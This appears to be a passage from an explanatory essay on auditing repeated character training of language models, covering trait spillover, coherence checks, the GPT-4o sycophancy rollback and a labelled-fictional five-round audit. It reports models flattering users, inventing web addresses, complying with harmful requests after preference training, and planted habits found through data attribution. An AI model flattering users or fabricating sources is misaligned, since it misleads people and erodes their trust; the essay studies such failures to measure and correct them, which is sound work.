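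The uninviting prompts also need to cover many subjects. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found a cluster of flattering answers to physics questions in Dolci, a public preference dataset. In one pair, the preferred answer tells a confused student that the confusion shows deep thinking. After DPO on this data, Llama 3.1 8B's score for praising the user on 100 physics prompts rose from 1.32 to 2.18. A test set without physics questions could have missed this increase.

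In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote 5% of the SFT answers and gave 5% of the DPO prompts new preference pairs to show a chosen trait. That was enough to teach Llama all five traits they tried, including cheerfulness and a habit of working goblins into answers. This suggests that a few hundred caricatures among 12,000 transcripts could matter in a self-generated round. Traits often appeared at different rates on everyday instructions and benchmark questions, so neither set alone would give a reliable estimate of spillover.

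### Off-target traits that nobody listed

The same study shows that general ability can improve while safety declines, which makes it a poor substitute for the off-target test. In each of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, DPO on public preference data raised average benchmark accuracy but lowered the average safety score. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.43 while safety fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The share of harmful answers rose from 15.7% to 21.7%.

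Some of the change may have been welcome, because Llama also refused fewer harmless requests. Its compliance on a test of such requests rose from 89% to 99%. When refusals fall, an evaluator should measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately before deciding whether the model has failed.

Other changes were too unusual for anyone to have listed in advance. On 100 prompts about sensitive resources, Llama went from making up 37 web addresses to making up 412. Bhalla and colleagues found candidates like this by analysing the data before training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that often match recognisable concepts, and tested which features differed between preferred and rejected answers. To decide which off-target traits to score, a developer could run the same comparison on the chosen and rejected answers of a DPO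 round, or on the transcripts of two successive SFT rounds.

The problem was hard to fix even after the cause was found. Filtering out preferred answers that contained web addresses reduced the count only from 412 to 354. The strongest correction to the training reward lowered the score for praise on physics questions to 1.80, still well above where it started. This is another reason to test each round before the next one trains on its output.

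### Coherence and realism

A trait can grow stronger without becoming forced, and Maiya and colleagues tried to measure the difference. Besides the coherence comparison with round 0 reported earlier, they had the judge compare the fully trained models with prompted and steered ones, taking the desired traits into account. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the character-trained model, with standard errors.

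| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the system prompt | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Activation steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Distillation only (round 0) | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

Only Gemma's result against prompting is compatible with an even split. When prompted, Gemma seemed to the researchers to express the traits more realistically and with less exaggeration than the other two models.

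The judge was meant to catch answers that show a trait without making a point. For example, when Llama was steered towards sarcasm and asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, it produced long chains of hyphenated words in capital letters. The character-trained model was also sarcastic, congratulating the user on their research, but it pointed out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people choose to vaccinate themselves.

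The win rates probably overstate the gap. Maiya and colleagues kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, which removes the closest pairs. Suppose 40 of 100 verdicts flip and character training wins 46 of the remaining 60. The reported win rate would be 77%, but counting each flipped verdict as half a win gives 66%. They recommend adding human raters and a second judge.

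The comparison with steering depends on the steering strength, which the researchers set by hand for each model, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Weaker steering might have produced text that read better. The win rates also show only that the alternatives did worse. Because none of the comparisons includes the untrained model, they can't show whether the trained model stayed as coherent as it was before training.

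The most useful measures for a repeated-training audit are the comparison with round 0 and an absolute coherence score. Both should come from prompts that played no part in choosing the model. Jin and colleagues picked the strongest settings that kept average coherence at 75 or more on one set of questions. On new questions, the chosen settings met that floor for all three traits in Gemma, two in Qwen and one in Llama.

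In an appendix on realism, Maiya and colleagues argue that earlier malicious personas behave like cartoon villains and that theirs are subtler. Their evidence is one pair of answers to a user who has had enough of her husband. A GPT-4o model from another study, which had become malicious after narrow fine-tuning, suggested hiring a hitman. Maiya and colleagues' character-trained Llama asked what felt most suffocating about the marriage and whether there was any real justification for continuing it.

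The example is persuasive but anecdotal, since the models and training methods differ and the researchers report no measurements. It also shows that a more realistic answer isn't necessarily safer. A judge scoring malice might well rate the hitman answer higher, but a real person might be more likely to follow the quieter one. A developer could measure realism by showing readers pairs of answers with the same trait score and asking which one a sensible person with that trait might write.

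Variety needs a separate check because a model can lose it while each answer still looks good on its own. When Maiya and colleagues repeatedly asked the original Llama for a haiku, it kept returning to winter and moonlight. After distillation, the humorous model still wrote about snowflakes, and after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn. The change could mean more variety or just a new recurring image, and ten more haiku would show which.

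### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users may approve of a trait even when it has become excessive, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

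The checks before launch gave a mixed picture.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Covered mainly direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
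| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and decided to launch. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

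The level test would have required a sycophancy score and a limit, and OpenAI's launch checks included neither. User approval could not replace them, because a thumbs-up records whether one answer pleased one person. Flattery becomes a problem through repetition, since a user who is praised for every idea can't tell from the praise which ideas are good. OpenAI made a related point in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, where it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

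Small steps add up over repeated training, much as changes that each passed their own test can add up when combined, so the tests have to run on the finished model as well.

Afterwards OpenAI said that it would treat personality and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and an optional early trial for users. OpenAI's decision to count qualitative evidence is a reason for a character-training audit to have a few people who know the intended character talk to each round's model at length, and to investigate when they dislike it and can't say why.

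### Does exaggeration give itself away?

A coherence check alone can miss runaway exaggeration. In the SFT and document experiments by Roe and colleagues, the writing usually collapsed as a trait grew, so a good check would probably catch most cases. In their continued DPO runs, however, judged coherence mostly stayed high. They call continued DPO the most concerning setting they studied, because a model can become much more biased and still appear to work.

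The shrinking sentences in those runs made the damage detectable only because someone had thought to measure sentence length, which weakens the claim that exaggeration is self-evident.

Jin and colleagues provide further evidence that a strong trait need not damage coherence. When they continued training their add-on network for Qwen3-8B, its average score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination rose from 78.7 to 93.7, while coherence stayed at about 82. However, they were deliberately steering the model with training examples selected for showing the trait, and their coherence score measures only whether an answer is intelligible. The result therefore doesn't show that self-training will make a model both extreme and fluent.

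How easy runaway exaggeration is to spot probably depends largely on the kind of trait. Roe and colleagues' hopeless and lucky models ended in obvious repetition, but their sycophantic models could stay fluent, because sycophancy grows through what the model agrees with. GPT-4o and the model that talked about goblins were also fluent. OpenAI contrasts the goblin habit with bugs that show up as a collapsing evaluation score.

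The other weakness is that coherence can break down too late to be a useful warning. If the target range ends at a score of 70 and the writing breaks down at 95, a model at 85 is already exaggerated but still coherent. Checking for coherence may stop a useless model from being released, but it gives little help in deciding whether this round went too far. The claim that exaggeration becomes obvious on its own seems right for the most extreme runs of some traits but unsafe as a general rule.

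User preferences might limit exaggeration even where coherence does not. Roe and colleagues note that users may stop preferring a model once a trait becomes extreme. With GPT-4o, the problem became clear within days, but only after the update had reached everyone.

### Who decides that a trait is excessive

Developers, raters and users can all claim to decide how much of a trait is too much, and they often disagree. OpenAI writes that the goblins were delightful or annoying depending on whom you asked. In its statement on the rollback, it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not suit them all. It therefore promised a choice of default personalities and said it was looking at ways to gather broader, democratic feedback. Such a choice gives users more say over how strong a trait is, but each personality still needs its own limits, since the goblins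 came from the reward for one of them, Nerdy.

A written constitution can conflict with human raters because raters usually see one answer at a time, while a constitution describes conduct across all conversations. Raters also take the position of the person who asked, but a constitution can also protect people outside the conversation or the user's longer-term interests. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, was a better guide than the users, who approved of behaviour it explicitly discourages.

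A constitution's text can also be a worse guide than raters' judgement. One line in Maiya and colleagues' humorous constitution describes finding ways to bring levity even to serious or complex topics. A model that jokes about a user's debts is arguably following that line, but most raters would probably call the joke spillover. The sycophantic and remorseful constitutions deliberately ask for behaviour that almost any rater would find excessive, so for those personas excess can only mean going beyond what the developer intended.

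Preference labels also don't show whether a trait has strengthened as intended or become exaggerated. In Dolci, the flattering physics answers were the preferred ones, so a model that learned to flatter was doing what the labels rewarded. Roe and colleagues advise developers who train repeatedly on feedback to track undesirable traits that human graders tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. For these traits, the people whose ratings trained the model are the wrong people to judge whether it has gone too far.

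A developer could use the constitution to decide which behaviours are unacceptable at any strength, such as praising a dangerous plan, and use raters to judge when other traits become too strong. For playfulness, an evaluator could show raters answers at several known strengths and ask whether each is too playful. Suppose 10% say yes at a score of 50, 20% at 60, 45% at 70 and 80% at 80. If the developer accepts complaints from one rater in four, the ceiling should be about 62, well below the 70 in the plan. Another developer might accept more complaints to get a more distinctive assistant. The ratings help predict how many people would complain at each ceiling, but the developer still has to choose one.

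The panel should set the acceptable range before round 1. People who have worked with a playful model for months may come to hear it as normal, and if someone widens the range after seeing the scores, almost any model will pass. If later complaints show that the range was wrong, the developer should record the change and the reason for it, then score all the saved rounds against both the old and new ranges.

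## A worked audit of five rounds

This project and its numbers are fictional. A developer wants a playful, curious assistant. Before round 1, the developer sets a target judge score for playfulness of 55 to 70 on prompts that invite it, and a limit of 20 on prompts that don't. Round 0 is a model distilled from a teacher. In each of the five rounds that follow, the latest model writes 20,000 transcripts with the constitution in its prompt, a filter model keeps the 12,000 it rates most playful, and SFT on those produces the next model. A separate judge model, which isn't used to choose the data, scores the test answers.

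The test has 120 inviting prompts and 120 others, such as tax questions and messages about a bereavement. Each model answers every prompt five times, in about 300 words each time. The projection uses the playfulness direction from round 0 and only the inviting prompts.

| Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score, inviting prompts | 30 | 48 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 67 |
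| Judge score, other prompts | 12 | 15 | 17 | 24 | 37 | 55 |
| Favourite phrases, ratio to human use | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 17 |
| Projection, in round 0 standard deviations | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Coherence | 92 | 92 | 91 | 91 | 88 | 80 |

### Reading the rows

On inviting prompts, the score enters the target range at round 2 and then gains 5, 3 and 1 points over the next three rounds. The gains shrink by about half or more each time, so the score is approaching about 68. With 120 prompts and five answers to each, the test can detect changes of about 4 points or more, so the last two gains could be noise. This row passes the tests for level and growth.

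On the other prompts, the score rises by 5 points over the first two rounds and then by 7, 13 and 18, passing the limit of 20 at round 3. Subtracting this row from the one above gives 18, 33, 41, 39, 29 and 12. The model got better at telling when a joke would fit up to round 2, then got worse from round 3 onwards. Averaging the two sets would have hidden this decline, because the average climbs steadily from 21 to 61. It enters the target range only at round 5, when the model jokes nearly as much on prompts where a joke doesn't fit as on prompts where it does.

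The phrase ratio rose from 1.1 to 2.1 over two rounds, then roughly doubled each round. If people use the listed phrases ("plot twist", say) 100 times per million words, the 360,000 words of test answers contain about 76 uses at round 2 and 144 at round 3. The interval for that increase is about 1.4 to 2.5 times, so the increase is real. By round 5 there is one use for every two answers. The phrases may also explain part of the spillover, since they can appear in an answer to any prompt and the judge may count them as playful. Deleting them from the saved answers and rescoring those answers would show how much.

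The projection levels off as the target score does, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both rows come from the inviting prompts and neither can detect spillover. A stale direction is a less likely explanation, because the directions Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested still worked after far more training than five rounds of SFT. The developer should also project the answers to the other prompts, which takes one more pass through each model.

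Coherence stays within the noise until round 4, when it is 4 points below round 0. By then the phrase ratio is already 8.2.

### Which round to keep

Round 2 is the last round to keep. Round 1 is still too bland at 48, and round 3 fails on spillover. But round 2 passes only narrowly. Its phrase ratio is nearly double round 0's, and if the limit on the other prompts were 15 instead of 20, no round would pass. The developer would then have to repair the data and train again from round 0.

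Someone watching only the target score would have shipped round 5, because its score is inside the range, growth has almost stopped, and the projection is consistent with this. Someone who wanted the score nearest the middle of the range would have chosen round 3, at 63. That mistake is more tempting because round 3's coherence is still 91. OpenAI made a similar choice with the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it proactively.

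The table has no row for off-target traits, and the developer needs one before releasing round 2. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five models to be warmer. On consequential tasks, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The developer needs to test a playful assistant in the same way, on questions where a wrong answer matters.

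### Comparing the data of rounds 2 and 3

Since the trouble starts at round 3, the developer should begin with batch 3, the transcripts that the round 2 model wrote and the round 3 model trained on, and compare it with batch 2. Counting the phrases before and after filtering separates the writer from the filter. Suppose the results are:

| Share of transcripts with a listed phrase | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
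|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 candidates | 7% | 8% |
| The 12,000 that the filter kept | 7% | 12% |

The writer hardly changed, but the filter went from keeping 60% of the transcripts containing the phrase in batch 2, the same as its overall rate, to keeping 90% of them in batch 3. Someone may have edited the filter's instructions or switched to a newer version between the rounds. If the share of candidates containing the phrase had instead risen from 7% to 12%, the source would be the round 2 model, and the next step would be to examine how it responds to the constitution.

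The counts should be separate for self-reflections and self-conversations, because one joke can fill a whole conversation. For example, two sarcastic models trained by Maiya and colleagues analyzed watching paint dry in extreme detail.

Counting listed phrases misses any change that isn't on the list, so a language model should also compare the batches without one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a model can note the differences between pairs of documents, one from each dataset, and then condense its notes into at most ten hypotheses. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested such hypotheses on prompts not used to produce them, recording how often each one applied and how often, when it did, it identified the right model. A hypothesis that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice was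 right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts. A difference that rare can still matter, since a small share of the training data can be enough to teach a habit.

### Scoring the same answer with and without the phrase

The next step is to test whether the filter rewards the phrase itself. Transcripts that contain the phrase may also be funnier or longer, so comparing them with other transcripts is not enough. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task. Rewriting a single answer to add or remove the phrase, then comparing the two versions, controls for these differences more tightly.

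Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite an answer to show more of one feature, such as jargon or flattery, and then to rewrite the result to undo that change. Comparing the two rewritten versions keeps the side effects of rewriting from being counted as effects of the feature. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Language model evaluators chose the more flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

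For the invented project, the developer would take 100 transcripts that contain a listed phrase, have a model remove it, and then have the model put it back. Three results are worth planning for:

- The filter prefers the version with the phrase in 72 pairs and people prefer it in 48. The filter is rewarding the phrase, and needs a new rubric or a replacement before anyone trains again.
- The filter and the people both split about evenly. Selection is not the cause, so the increase comes from the writer or from training.
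- Both prefer the phrase. It is pleasant once and tiresome when repeated, so a cap on how many transcripts may contain it would help more than a new filter.

A preference in 72 pairs could still be too slight to affect which transcripts survive. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to depend less on surface features, tests for this by neutralising the feature in the preferred answer, leaving the prompt and the other answer unchanged, and checking whether the preference flips. Here, the developer would remove the phrase from the kept transcripts and count how many then fall below the filter's cut-off.

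### Running round 3 again

Reading the data can suggest a cause, but confirming it requires retraining. The developer trains the round 0 model on batch 3 to test whether that batch is enough to cause the change without the training from rounds 1 and 2. As controls, the developer also trains the round 0 model on batch 2 and repeats round 3 from the round 2 weights with a new random seed.

| Result, as phrase ratio | What it implies | What to do |
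|---|---|---|
| Round 0 model reaches about 4 on batch 3 and about 2 on batch 2 | Batch 3 is enough by itself | Repair the batch or the filter, then retrain round 3 from round 2 |
| Round 0 model reaches about 2 on either batch | The jump depended on the accumulated weights | Restart each round from round 0, or stop after two rounds |
| Round 0 model lands near 3 on batch 3 | Data and weights both contributed | Repair the batch first, then test continued training again |
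| Repeat from round 2 gives about 2 instead of 4 | The original round 3 was partly bad luck | Train several copies of round 3 and test each one |

Roe and colleagues' results support the restarting remedy in the second row, since their DPO runs mostly stopped amplifying traits when each round restarted. The developer should also score the reruns on the other prompts. If the phrase ratio returns but the spillover doesn't, the two problems have different causes.

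Each rerun needs more than one seed. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit in a small model, answering one nonsense word with another. Three runs with identical settings ended with the habit in 100%, 40% and 70% of test answers. Methods that trace a habit to particular training outputs by comparing gradients (the weight changes each output would cause) also gave different results with different seeds. Using three seeds for each of the three reruns would mean nine training runs.

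If the data is the cause, the developer can look for the responsible transcripts by removing the likely ones and retraining, but must compare the result with removing the same number at random. In an earlier version of his set-up, Nautiyal retrained without the outputs that had earned a bonus for the habit, and the habit's rate fell by 15 to 35 percentage points across three seeds. Removing the same number of random outputs had no effect.

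Random changes are sometimes more harmful. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They ranked the 378,341 training pairs by how closely each matched the change in the model's activations, modified the top 30,000 and retrained the model.

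| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Removed | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Preferred and rejected answers swapped | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Swapping random pairs removed about a third of the harmful answers, so without that control the ranking would have seemed more effective than it was. Xiao and Aranguri have not tested their ranking on SFT data. The developer in the invented project may not need it, because a word search finds the 1,440 transcripts in batch 3 that contain a listed phrase. If removing them brings the ratio back to about 2 and removing 1,440 others leaves it near 4, the developer has found the source. If neither removal lowers the ratio, the habit is probably spread through the batch in wordings that the list doesn't include.

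### A one-page report

Readers can check an audit only if the report includes its settings, and most public reports leave some out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. The paper groups what a report should contain into five stages, from design to publication. The template below adapts these stages to repeated character training and is filled in for the invented project.

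| Field | Entry for the invented project |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep round 2, subject to the off-target tests. Round 3 broke the spillover limit and doubled the phrase ratio. |
| Target, and when the developer set it | 55–70 on inviting prompts and at most 20 on others, set before round 1 |
| Training | Five continued SFT rounds; 12,000 of 20,000 self-written transcripts per round; constitution in the writer's prompt |
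| Test prompts | 120 inviting and 120 others; no matches in any training batch |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p (a second limit on random sampling), length cap, system prompt, reasoning on or off |
| Judge | Exact version, rubric, scores on planted responses, agreement with human raters |
| Comparisons | Round 0, matched human text, control branch |
| Results | Every measure at every round with its interval, including measures that the developer tried and dropped |
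| Training repeats | One run of rounds 1 to 5; three seeds for each rerun of round 3 |
| Off-target traits | Factual accuracy and refusals: not yet tested |
| Cause and fix | Filter favoured stock phrases in batch 3; developer replaced it |
| Known gaps | English only; no conversations longer than one turn |

Users should also see the "Known gaps" row. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes, and promised to list known limitations with future updates.

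### The minimum without access to the weights

An outside auditor can't project activations, rerun a round or read the transcripts, but can still measure most of what mattered in this example. The minimum set is:

1. Saved answers to fixed sets of inviting and other prompts at every release, with the exact model identifier, the date and the settings. The oldest saved answers stand in for round 0.
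2. A judge's score for the trait on each set separately, from a judge that the auditor can keep unchanged.
3. Counts of recurring phrases and openings, compared with human text and with the oldest answers, plus a fresh open search at each release.
4. A coherence score and the average answer length, with a person reading some 50 answers without knowing which release wrote them.

These measures would have produced every row of the invented table except the projection, which agreed with the target score and did not change the decision.

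The date matters as much for the tested model as for a judge. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro, under the same identifier, with a version that repeats itself less. An auditor who tested the old version on 24 September and the new one two days later might have credited character training with the drop in repetition. Running a few dozen of the prompts every week would help date such changes.

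Open comparison also works with only a model's outputs. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way and found undocumented differences. For example, the newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. The same approach failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in answers to ordinary prompts. An auditor who suspects a particular hidden trait therefore has to write prompts that would reveal it.
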